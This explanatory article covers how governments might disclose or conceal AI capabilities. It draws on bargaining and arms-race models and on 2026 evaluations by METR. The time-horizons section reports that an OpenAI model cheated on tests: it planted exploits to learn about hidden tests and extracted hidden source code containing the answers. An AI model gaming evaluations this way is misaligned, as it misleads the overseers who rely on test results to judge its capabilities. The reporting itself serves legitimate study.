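# Disclosure of AI capabilities between governments under strategic uncertainty

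## What a government could disclose about its AI, and what it may not know itself

A government discloses its AI capabilities when it deliberately gives another government information about what its artificial intelligence systems can do. The subject belongs to international security, and most of its ideas come from older work on secret weapons, bargaining and arms control. It has become pressing with the growth of general-purpose AI models, which are large neural networks that companies in a handful of countries train with enormous amounts of computing power. These models write software, solve mathematical problems, translate and draft plans. A capability here means what such a system can do together with the people and resources around it, regardless of what its owner intends. A model that can find flaws in the software of an air-defence network has that capability whether its owner wants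 to attack the network or repair it.

A government that acquires a powerful AI system may have to decide what to tell its rivals before its own experts know how strong the system is. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security. None felt confident predicting how AI would change relations between states. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed the US Defense Department's AI centre, told them that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

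### The choices open to the owner

The simplest option is to conceal the capability. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. Secrecy matters most for a clandestine capability, one that loses much of its value once the adversary knows enough to counter it. For example, a method for breaking a cipher is of little use after the other side changes the cipher. But a government can't use a hidden capability to deter an adversary or win concessions in negotiations.

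Officials can hint at a capability through a remark in a speech, an odd line in a budget, or a leak that nobody denies. The rival then suspects something without learning enough to build a countermeasure, though it may also miss the hint or imagine something far worse than the truth. A government can instead state the capability plainly, but this convinces few because such a claim is easy to make. It can also demonstrate the system, which proves that the system is at least as capable as what was shown.

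Using the system against the rival proves more, but it gives up surprise and may provoke retaliation. Even then, the rival may not learn whose system it was, because cyberattacks and sabotage can stay covert. Karl Mueller raises this problem in his work on averting attacks, which appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Finally, a government can let foreign or neutral experts inspect the system on agreed terms, although methods for checking a claim without exposing the system are still at an early stage. A government can also combine these approaches, hiding a system from one rival, hinting at it to another and opening it to an ally.

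The government also has to choose what to disclose: that the capability exists, how strong it is, how it works, or what it is for. A company case from November 2026 shows how strength can be disclosed without method. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic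 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A government that wanted a rival to believe in its capability without being able to copy it would face the same trade-off.

More disclosure is not always safer. Pruet and colleagues point out that a state that knows little about its rivals may become fearful enough to strike first, or complacent enough to be surprised, while a state that knows a lot about them may become confident enough to start a war it expects to win. They consider it difficult to decide when to release information about clandestine capabilities, and they leave the question open.

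Discussions of disclosure conflate three uncertainties: what the rival has, what one's own system can do, and what that ability would be worth in war or diplomacy. Espionage can reduce doubt about a rival's system, and better tests can reduce doubt about one's own, but neither can establish what the ability would be worth.

### What the rival has

Satellites and radar can observe a missile's size, launcher and flight tests. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Software is easy to copy, hide and show selectively. Pruet and colleagues add that an advance inside a small data centre may be nearly impossible to see from outside.

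AI is also dual-use, meaning the same system can serve civilian and military ends. A model that helps a bank find flaws in its own software can help an intelligence service find flaws in someone else's. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that outside signals alone could show whether a data centre's computing power serves civilian or military purposes. Outsiders can assess the inputs more easily. The most advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain and each can perform only so many operations per second, so a rival can estimate how much computing power a country commands. From that estimate, the rival can infer something about what the country could have trained, but not how good the result is, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

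Companies build the most capable models and hold them for some time before the public or most officials see them. The Indian Express, citing METR's study, reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that policy makers struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens within the companies. Government testers narrow this gap where companies give them early access, but they do not close it. If one government asks another what its country's AI can do, an honest answer may be several months out of date. Brundage judges the leading companies far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their work, so a rival with good spies could even know more than the officials who answer.

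### What one's own system can do

Even when a government can test its model at leisure, the results usually give only a lower bound on capability. Solving a problem by legitimate means shows that the model can do it, but a failure may be due to poor instructions, missing tools or too little computing time. Recent models can spend more computation on reasoning before they answer, and Pruet and colleagues note that this has made the problem worse, because many tasks that look impossible at low effort become feasible at high effort. A tester who stops early therefore learns little about the upper limit of the model's capability.

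A model's measured capability also depends on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a neutral set of supporting software. It scored 99.9% with a more specialised set, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. An agency that had run only the neutral version would have underestimated what the same model could do with specialised software.

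How wide the doubt can be is clearest in METR's time horizons, probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours has the form 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half, so *h* is the "50% time horizon". It measures the difficulty of the work, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and has nothing to do with how long the model can run unattended. METR's figures for two models of 2026 were these:

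| Model and scoring rule | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached the ceiling of METR's test. METR warns that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and the upper end of the interval for this model is more than six times the lower end. The uncertainty was already large in January, when one of the method's main developers discussed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a note for METR (2026). The estimate for that model was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over twenty. The developer had no idea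 whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and complained that there were too few long tasks for testing future models.

METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than from any public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

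The estimate then varies by a factor of more than twenty depending on how cheating is scored, and each scoring rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard practice, tends to make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success tends to make the estimate too high, since reading the answer is not doing the work. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rises to 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work. METR considered none of the numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend, and judged from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A defence ministry might also conclude from the same runs that getting round a test through flaws in its software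 is itself a capability, with obvious uses in espionage.

Benchmarks can also overstate what a model can do. Developers train their models heavily on problems that a computer can grade, and the January note for METR concedes that it is hard to build gradable tasks that do not overstate performance in real work. The technology writer Ramez Naam goes much further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contending that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in daily use than the charts imply, and that the gap is widening. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. By then, recent models could finish work that takes a person about a week, according to a figure that Faisal (2026) relays second-hand in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. But when the models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according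 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. So a good score sets a lower bound on a model's ability at the kind of task tested, but no bound, upper or lower, on its ability to do the job of an intelligence analyst or a fleet commander.

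More access does not remove the doubt. METR reported that after it had seen Anthropic's internal evidence, researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of it. They agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but differed on whether those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had. Most governments would start with much less information than either organization had.

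### What the capability would be worth

Pruet and colleagues ask readers to suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The field would then have made a century's progress by 2040. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service. Three NATO countries and Russia rest much of their nuclear deterrence on the difficulty of finding such submarines. The factor of ten is an assumption, not a forecast, and comes from a company that sells AI, but the mechanism is at least specific. Superconductors are exceptionally sensitive to the magnetic disturbance of a metal hull, and materials that worked at higher temperatures would make such sensors practical at sea. AI shows promise in the search for those materials, though nobody has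 confirmed a breakthrough.

The owner of that AI might know that the model had proposed a promising material. It would not know whether factories could make the material, whether a network of sensors would work in real oceans, or whether the network could find every submarine on the day of a strike. James Fearon, a political scientist, makes this last point in Kreps and colleagues. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy several submarines at once, along with mobile launchers and bombers, through thousands of uncertain steps that no one can rehearse under real conditions. He does not see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The other side would also adapt, by using decoys or moving its submarines into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

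Fearon expects AI to disturb the nuclear balance much less than Pruet and colleagues fear in their OpenAI paper. His case is strongest against the possibility of a complete first strike. It is weaker against smaller changes, because he grants that a partial improvement could add to mutual fear in an intense crisis. The two accounts are similar on measurement, since Pruet and colleagues find no sound way to project how far AI will speed up science, and Fearon finds no way to test the military result in advance.

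An AI system's value also depends on the opponent. Many military operations contain traps, moves that look attractive until one calculates far enough ahead. According to Pruet and colleagues, a side whose AI plans beyond that depth can set traps that an opponent whose AI plans less far ahead cannot avoid. The same system could therefore be decisive against one rival and useless against another. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told the interviewers that a feast is no use to a person whose jaw is wired shut; similarly, a system's value depends on whether its owner's institutions can use it.

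An AI's skill at diplomacy is even harder to test. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, observe that governments pursue several goals at once, hide their preferences and never see how a negotiation would have gone otherwise, so testers have no agreed right answer to score against. They screened the titles and abstracts of nearly 80,000 publications and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for this kind of work. Secrecy may partly explain why there are so few, since states have reasons to hide which tasks they give to AI and how they judge the results.

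### Why a plain statement settles little

Theorists of international relations distinguish *private information* from *shared ignorance*. Private information is what one side knows and the other does not, such as the result of a secret test. Under shared ignorance, neither side knows how powerful a capability is, including the side that owns it. In June 2026, for example, nobody knew GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, not even OpenAI. Formal models of bargaining treat the two conditions differently. The difference matters greatly in practice because a government can choose to disclose private information, but under shared ignorance it has only ambiguous evidence to share.

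An *incentive to misrepresent* is a side's reason to overstate or understate its strength to get a better deal. A government may exaggerate to frighten a rival, or play down a lead so that the rival does not hurry to catch up. Because both sides know this, neither trusts the other's claims. A *costly signal* is an action that a side would not take if its claim were false, because the action would then do it too much harm. Inviting inspectors into a data centre can be one, if they would expose a false claim.

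Honest disclosure does not solve a *commitment problem*, in which a side cannot credibly promise not to exploit greater power later. A rival that believes everything it is told about a fast-growing capability may conclude that it should launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects to be weaker later. Pruet and colleagues reason that if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they arrive abruptly and bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, the temptation to attack grows. The rival therefore most needs to know how strong the system will be in a year or two, which the owner knows even less well than the system's strength today.

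## Bargaining models: how a hidden or untested capability changes a negotiation

War harms both sides, and governments know this before they start one. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, both would be better off agreeing to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two rational governments might still fail to reach such an agreement. He set aside leaders who are irrational, or who enjoy a war's gains while others suffer the harm, though he thought such leaders important. Later theorists based many of their models of secrecy and arming on his answer, and those models apply, up to a point, to a hidden AI system much as they do to a hidden missile.

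### Why a deal exists at all

Fearon illustrates the idea with two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so a fight is worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

More generally, let the stake be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that side A would win a war, and let *a* and *b* be the damage the war would do to A and B. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both sides prefer peace on any terms that give A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width *a* + *b*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

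The result needs three assumptions. First, there must be a true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. Second, neither side must prefer an even chance of getting everything to the certainty of getting half. Third, the stake must be divisible, either directly or through side payments or trades on other issues. Fearon considered all three mild, though he granted that Hitler may have been an exception to the second.

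Suppose that governments A and B are in a dispute over a territory, and A has built an AI system that may be able to blind B's air defences. The territory is worth 1, and war would cost each side 0.1. If the system works, A would win a war with probability 0.8, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.7 to 0.9. If it doesn't, A would win with probability 0.5, and the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. A peaceful deal exists in both cases, but no single division falls inside both ranges.

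### When only the owner knows

Suppose A knows whether its system works, while B thinks it works with probability *q*. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights. If the system works, A will refuse anything under 0.7, because it expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war. If the system is useless, A will accept 0.4. B can therefore offer 0.7, which A will accept in either case, or offer 0.4 and face a war with probability *q*.

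| B's offer to A | If the system works | If it doesn't | B's average at *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | A fights, B expects 0.1 | A accepts, B keeps 0.6 | 0.40 |

The low offer is worth 0.6 − 0.5*q* to B on average, and the safe one is worth 0.3, so B makes the low offer whenever *q* is below 0.6. At *q* = 0.4, it is therefore rational for B to run a 40% risk of war. The general threshold is *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is the amount by which the capability raises A's chance of winning and *C* is the combined cost of war. A stronger capability or a lower cost of war therefore widens the range of beliefs in which B makes the low offer. If the system raised A's chance of winning to 0.95 instead of 0.8, B would make the low offer at any *q* below about 0.69.

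A hint changes B's offer only if it moves B's belief past the threshold. A leak that raises B's belief from 0.2 to 0.5 doesn't change the offer, and if the system works, the war still happens. A leak that raises it from 0.5 to 0.65 prevents the war. An owner that hints too weakly may therefore reveal part of its secret and gain nothing.

How far the 40% depends on the set-up can be checked by altering one assumption at a time, with *q* still at 0.4:

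| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| War costs each side 0.25 | B makes the safe offer and there is no war |
| B dislikes risk (it values a share at its square root) | B gambles only when *q* is below about 0.34, so it makes the safe offer and there is no war |
| A makes the demand instead of B | Either A always demands 0.72 and B agrees, or A demands 0.9 when its system works and B often refuses, with a 24% risk of war |
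| Nobody can divide the territory or pay compensation | War in every case, whatever B knows |

A can't persuade B just by saying that the system works. If B responded to that statement by offering 0.7, an A with a useless system would say the same thing and collect 0.7 instead of 0.4, so B has to ignore it. Fearon proves more generally that when the informed side can announce anything without penalty, the other side makes the same demand it would have made without an announcement, and the risk of war doesn't change. His proof covers cases where the side making the demand doesn't choose at random. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

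A costly signal could convince B that A's system works, but the condition is demanding. Suppose that once B knows the truth, the two sides split the savings from avoiding war equally, so that A gets 0.8 if its system works and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the system works, convincing B raises A's payoff from the 0.7 it would get in a war to 0.8. If the system is useless, fooling B raises A's payoff from 0.5 to 0.8. The signal must therefore cost A less than 0.1 if the system works and more than 0.3 if it doesn't. A bigger defence budget fails this test because it costs about the same either way. A live demonstration can meet it, since A has nothing to demonstrate if its system is useless. Fearon warns that signals such as mobilising troops, which convince because they create a real danger of war, may leave that danger higher than it was before.

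### When nobody knows

Now suppose A knows no more than B about whether its AI system works. Owners of untested systems are often in this position, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sides put the probability that the system works at 0.4, so A's chance of winning is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.62. A will accept any share of at least 0.52, and B would concede up to 0.72. B offers 0.52, A accepts, and there is no war. B is as uncertain about the capability as before, but A no longer knows anything that B doesn't.

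Over many such disputes, A would average 0.52 whether or not it knows the truth. B would average 0.48 when A doesn't know and 0.40 when it does. The difference of 0.08 is the expected loss from war, which is 40% of the combined cost of 0.2.

Whether a test raises the risk of war therefore depends on who watches it. If A tests its system in front of B, B will offer 0.7 after a success and 0.4 after a failure. A's average is still 0.52 and no war follows, provided that B learns nothing it could use to build a countermeasure. If A tests in private and B knows this, the 40% risk of war from the earlier game returns. A also has a reason to test in secret. If B believed that A hadn't tested and kept offering 0.52, A could accept the offer after a failed test and fight after a successful one, which would raise its average to about 0.59. So B can't rely on A's claim that it hasn't tested, just as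 it can't rely on A's claim to be strong.

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) reached a similar but broader result in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*. In their models, two states begin with no private information, decide how much to invest in arms, and then bargain. Across a large class of these models, each state has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

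In a one-sided version with the numbers used here, A decides in secret whether to build a system that is certain to work, at a cost of 0.1. If B were sure that A would build it, B would offer 0.7, and A could get that offer without building. If B were sure that A wouldn't, B would offer 0.4, and A would do better to build the system and fight, for a net 0.6. In the stable outcome, therefore, B can't be sure either way. A builds with probability 0.6, which leaves B indifferent between the two offers, and B offers 0.4 a third of the time. The two go to war in one case out of five. Meirowitz and Sartori think that their theory explains why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

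When neither side knows whether a capability works, they can avoid conflict only if their guesses are close enough. Suppose A thinks its untested system has a 90% chance of working and B thinks it has a 10% chance. A then puts its chance of winning at 0.77 and demands at least 0.67. B puts A's chance of winning at 0.53 and will concede at most 0.63. No deal satisfies both, even though neither is hiding anything. With these numbers, the bargaining range disappears only when their estimates of the chance that the system works differ by more than about 67 percentage points.

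Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational agents with the same evidence should reach the same beliefs, so conflicting estimates must come from private information. Fearon grants that analysts may reason differently about a complicated technology, but he counts this as bounded rationality and leaves it outside his theory. Such differences may be the usual case for AI. METR and Anthropic, for example, disagreed over evidence that both had seen, although they were not adversaries.

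Fearon also knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis concluded, from a rival's refusal to back down, that the rival was stronger than they had thought. This should sometimes happen if private information about strength often matters, so the lack of known cases is a problem for explanations that rely on such information. Leaders do often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight.

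If A and B disagree about evidence that both have already seen, A gains little by sharing more of the same kind. A demonstration might resolve the disagreement, but A estimates a one-in-ten chance that the system will fail in front of B.

### When disclosure lets the rival prepare

On the eve of the Russo-Japanese War in 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. Fearon argues that they could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe an unsupported claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have helped Russia prevent it.

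The same difficulty arises if B can patch its radars once it has seen how A's system works. Suppose that disclosure cuts A's chance of winning from 0.8 to *r*, that the two sides then split the savings from peace equally, and that concealment leads to war because B doubts the system enough to make the low offer, which A rejects. If A conceals the system, it fights and expects a payoff of 0.7. If A reveals it, war would be worth *r* − 0.1 to A, and its half of the savings adds 0.1, so it gets *r*. A therefore reveals only if *r* exceeds 0.7. The system raised A's chance of winning by 0.3, so A will give up at most a third of that gain to get a deal.

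That figure depends on how well A bargains. If B keeps all the savings from peace, A gets only *r* − 0.1 after disclosure, so it gains nothing by revealing even if B can't build a countermeasure. If A keeps all the savings, it reveals whenever *r* exceeds 0.6. A government that expects to do badly in negotiations therefore has more reason to conceal a capability. The model assumes that concealment leads to war, but if B already thought the system likely to work, with *q* above 0.6, it would offer 0.7 unprompted. A would still reveal only when *r* exceeded 0.7, but its silence would no longer cause a war.

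When *r* is below 0.7, B loses from A's silence too. B expects only 0.1 from a war against a working system, but it would keep 0.3 if it could commit to giving A 0.7 in return for the secret. Once A has shown the method and lost part of its advantage, however, B needs to give it only *r*. A foresees this and says nothing. Here the information problem persists because of a commitment problem. *Conceal or Reveal?*, Brendan Green and Austin Long's study of clandestine capabilities in peacetime, deals with the same trade-off.

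*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) shows, in a model with a single ultimatum, that a strong state may go beyond silence and pretend to be weak while it bargains, in order to keep tactical surprise. During a crisis, a strong state wants its opponent to know its strength so that it gets a better deal, but if war comes, it would rather have an opponent who underestimated it. Slantchev's motivating case is China's entry into the Korean War. American officials consulted allies, flew reconnaissance missions and read the Chinese press closely, and concluded that China would stay out. In late November 1950, as Slantchev recounts, they estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, when there were over 300,000 troops.

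A faces the same temptation in the air-defence example. When B makes the only offer, an A with a working system gets 0.7 whether or not B believes A has one. If surprise raised A's chance of winning even slightly above 0.8, A would want B to keep doubting. In that case, A may have deliberately caused B's low estimate.

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen and colleagues (2024) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies used a formal model to study when a state in a crisis should reveal a secret weapon. If the state is much stronger than its rival realises, it can reveal a weapon instead of moving forces. If the rival is similarly strong and taking reckless risks, the state can reveal a weapon to make the rival more cautious. A state whose army has done badly in another war can also reveal a new weapon to repair its reputation, as Jensen and colleagues expect Russia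 to do after its losses in Ukraine.

The case of the underestimated state resembles that of A facing a doubtful B. The case of the reckless rival drops Fearon's assumption that no state is risk-seeking. In all of these cases, the rival has to notice the display and draw the intended conclusion. Jensen and colleagues do not assume that it will, so they want diplomacy and deliberate crisis communication to accompany the display. They also observe that theorists have studied signals of resolve far more than signals of military power, and displaying an AI capability is a signal of power.

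### Reading a rival's silence

Suppose now that inspectors could check A's claims. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under a range of conditions, people who can prove what they know end up revealing all of it (reviewed in DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*).

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, all equally likely as far as B knows, and A's share in a deal equals whatever chance B believes it has. If A stayed silent in every case, B would assume the average, 0.65, so an A at 0.7 or 0.8 would get a larger share by calling in the inspectors. B would then know that a silent A must be at 0.5 or 0.6 and would offer 0.55, so an A at 0.6 would call them in as well. Only an A at 0.5 has no reason to, so B can infer from silence that A is at 0.5. Theorists call this unravelling. If it held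 for AI, no government would need to fear a rival's hidden strength, because any strong rival would already have proved its strength.

Unravelling, in which governments disclose their capabilities because silence would be taken as weakness, fails when B doesn't know whether A could prove its claim. A silent government may have a strong AI system but no acceptable way to demonstrate it. B also learns little from A's silence if A hasn't found out how good its own system is.

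An owner that offers evidence may be showing only selected results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender that publicly commits to one test, can then run more in private, and reports only the extra results it likes. Suppose that the audience is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender could run, and that the sender could gain by selecting results after the single test that would suit it best. The sender then does worse than if it could bind itself to that one test, because its freedom to pick results makes it less persuasive. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models a sender even more like the owner of a new AI model. This sender starts out ignorant, chooses in private which tests to run, and then decides what to report, so it can depart from what the audience expects both in testing and in reporting. Since an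 owner can cheaply run a model many times with different supporting software, a rival has good reason to wonder about the runs the owner withheld.

The ability to prove a claim can even hurt the side that has it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) covers senders who prefer not to be fully known, because the other side would then offer them only the minimum they would accept. In some equilibria these senders do worse than if they had no evidence to disclose. This can happen to A when B makes the only offer and *q* is 0.7. Without inspectors, B makes a safe offer of 0.7 in every case. With inspectors available, B can infer from A's silence that the system is useless and offer 0.4. A still gets 0.7 when its system works but only 0.4 when it doesn't, an average of 0.61. A government that is unsure of its own technology might resist a verification scheme for this reason alone.

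Unravelling also fails when inspection would expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country whose army may be weak or strong and that has a vulnerable point in one of two places. Its rival would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so the rival won't guess. Inspectors assessing the army would also discover the vulnerable point. A strong country may therefore keep them out, and if its rival thinks a strong army sufficiently unlikely, the two go to war. In the air-defence dispute, if exposing a weakness lowered A's payoff by 0.15, A would get 0.65 from an inspection and an equal split, which is less than the 0.7 it expects from fighting.

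DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a binding rule that determines its actions and disclosures based on the other side's rule. The rule could be a computer program that the other side can read. A's rule might admit B's inspectors only if B's rule commits it to give A 0.8 when they confirm that the system works, and not to exploit the weak point. Otherwise A keeps its secret and treats B as hostile. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such rules any feasible outcome can be stable, as long as it gives each player at least what that player could secure while the others punished it. Outcomes without war can meet this condition. Such rules would also let B compensate A for its secret, because B would commit to the compensation before seeing the secret.

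The theorem assumes that nobody can falsify a disclosure or break a rule. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems can't guarantee this and offer the result as an upper limit on what rational agents could achieve. Conditional disclosure also can't help an owner that doesn't know what its system can do.

### When the capability is still growing

The commitment problem at the centre of Fearon's account of preventive war can arise even when neither side has secrets. Suppose the territory yields 1 every year and both sides value next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's, so the territory is worth 10 in total. War would cost B 1, again a tenth of the total, and the winner would keep the territory permanently. Both sides know that A would win with probability 0.5 this year and 0.8 from next year on, when A's AI system will be ready.

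From next year, A can demand so much that B is barely willing to stay at peace, which leaves B with 0.1 a year. A can offer B at most this year's entire yield to compensate. Peace is then worth at most 1.9 to B, with 1 coming now and 0.9 from all later years. War now is worth 4 to B, so B attacks.

In general, suppose A's chance of winning will rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂. Let *d* be the weight each side puts on the next year and *b* be B's cost of war. B attacks when *d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ is greater than *b*(1 − *d*)². In this example, the first quantity is 0.22 and the second is 0.01. If A's chance rose only to 0.55, peace could be worth as much as 4.15 to B, and A could offer B enough to prevent an attack. Pruet and colleagues' distinction between gradual and abrupt benefits from AI rests on similar reasoning.

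B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects A to attack later. Fearon stresses that the two sides' agreement about their relative strength is part of the cause. An honest announcement that a system will be ready next year could therefore start the war, while secrecy could delay it until B found out. The way out he mentions is for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength. European powers once did something like this when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains.

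In that model, A's power grows whatever anyone does. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) instead lets the rising state choose whether to arm. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the rising state from arming, and peace holds. If the rival can't, the rising state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence of arming.

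We can use the numbers above to work out how little evidence B might need to attack. Suppose A and B now share the yearly yield equally. If A has no secret programme, B can keep collecting 0.5 a year, worth 5 in all. If A has one, B collects 0.5 this year and 0.1 a year afterwards, worth 1.4 in all. War now is still worth 4, so B attacks once it puts the probability of a secret programme above about 28%. At that level of suspicion, nearly three in four attacks would hit a country with no programme.

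This suggests that the timing of disclosure matters as much as its content. If a government reveals its investments while it can still stop them, its rival has a chance to object, and is reassured if there is nothing to find. Announcing a capability once nobody can stop its growth may only tell the rival how long it has left to attack. Early openness is hard with AI because outsiders may not be able to see an advance inside a small data centre.

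*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have developed weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections by a big power. Keeping the big power uncertain is a substitute for having the weapons, so the small power has less reason to build them and they are less likely to spread. But ambiguity also hides information, which can lead to serious mistakes, and it doesn't always protect the small power from attack. If the two sides can communicate, even messages that don't directly affect either side's payoffs can trigger inspections when the big power most needs them. However, the "tough" messages that make inspections more likely must also imply a greater risk that the small power acquires weapons.

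So secrecy gives a state an incentive to arm in one model and lets it do without arms in the other. For an AI capability, the effect of secrecy depends largely on whether a rival's suspicion deters as well as a working system would. If it does, a government can avoid the expense of building one; otherwise, secrecy mainly helps the government hide its work while it builds.

### What the models leave out

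None of these models predicts when a war will happen. Fearon concedes that private information and the lack of an authority to enforce agreements are constant features of world politics, so neither can explain by itself why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that because his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, the outcome of an individual dispute is close to chance, and a particular war is as hard to explain as the result of a coin toss.

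The models also treat each government as a single actor. With AI, a company may hold the private information, and the officials negotiating may have information that is months old. In the example, A knows whether its system works, but in a real government the engineers might know while ministers have heard an optimistic summary and generals don't believe it. A demonstration meant for the rival could be the first clear evidence that A's own cabinet sees.

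Most of these games also have only two players and one dispute. A government that shows B how its system works may in effect be showing everyone, and could lose its advantage over rivals that offered nothing in return. Reputation also carries over from one dispute to another. Fearon notes that a state may fight a war it would otherwise avoid because a concession would invite demands from others. A government could conceal or reveal an AI capability for similar reasons, to influence disputes that haven't started yet.

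The hardest assumption to carry over to AI is that both sides know what the possibilities are. Even under shared ignorance, A and B know that A would win with probability 0.8 if the system works and 0.5 if it doesn't, and that it works with probability 0.4. The owner of a new general-purpose model may not know what it could do in a war, let alone how much each ability would change the outcome. B would then have no value of *q* to compare with 0.6, and A could not work out whether *r* was above 0.7.

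## Race models: how knowing a rival's position changes speed and safety

The bargaining models assume that one side has already built a capability or will soon finish it. While governments are still building it, they have to decide how careful to be. Testing a system and fixing its faults take time and skilled people that could instead go into making it more powerful. A government that thinks a rival may finish first is tempted to skip some of that work, and if the technology is dangerous enough, any resulting accident harms everyone.

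*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found that an AI race can be more dangerous when each side can see how far the other has got.

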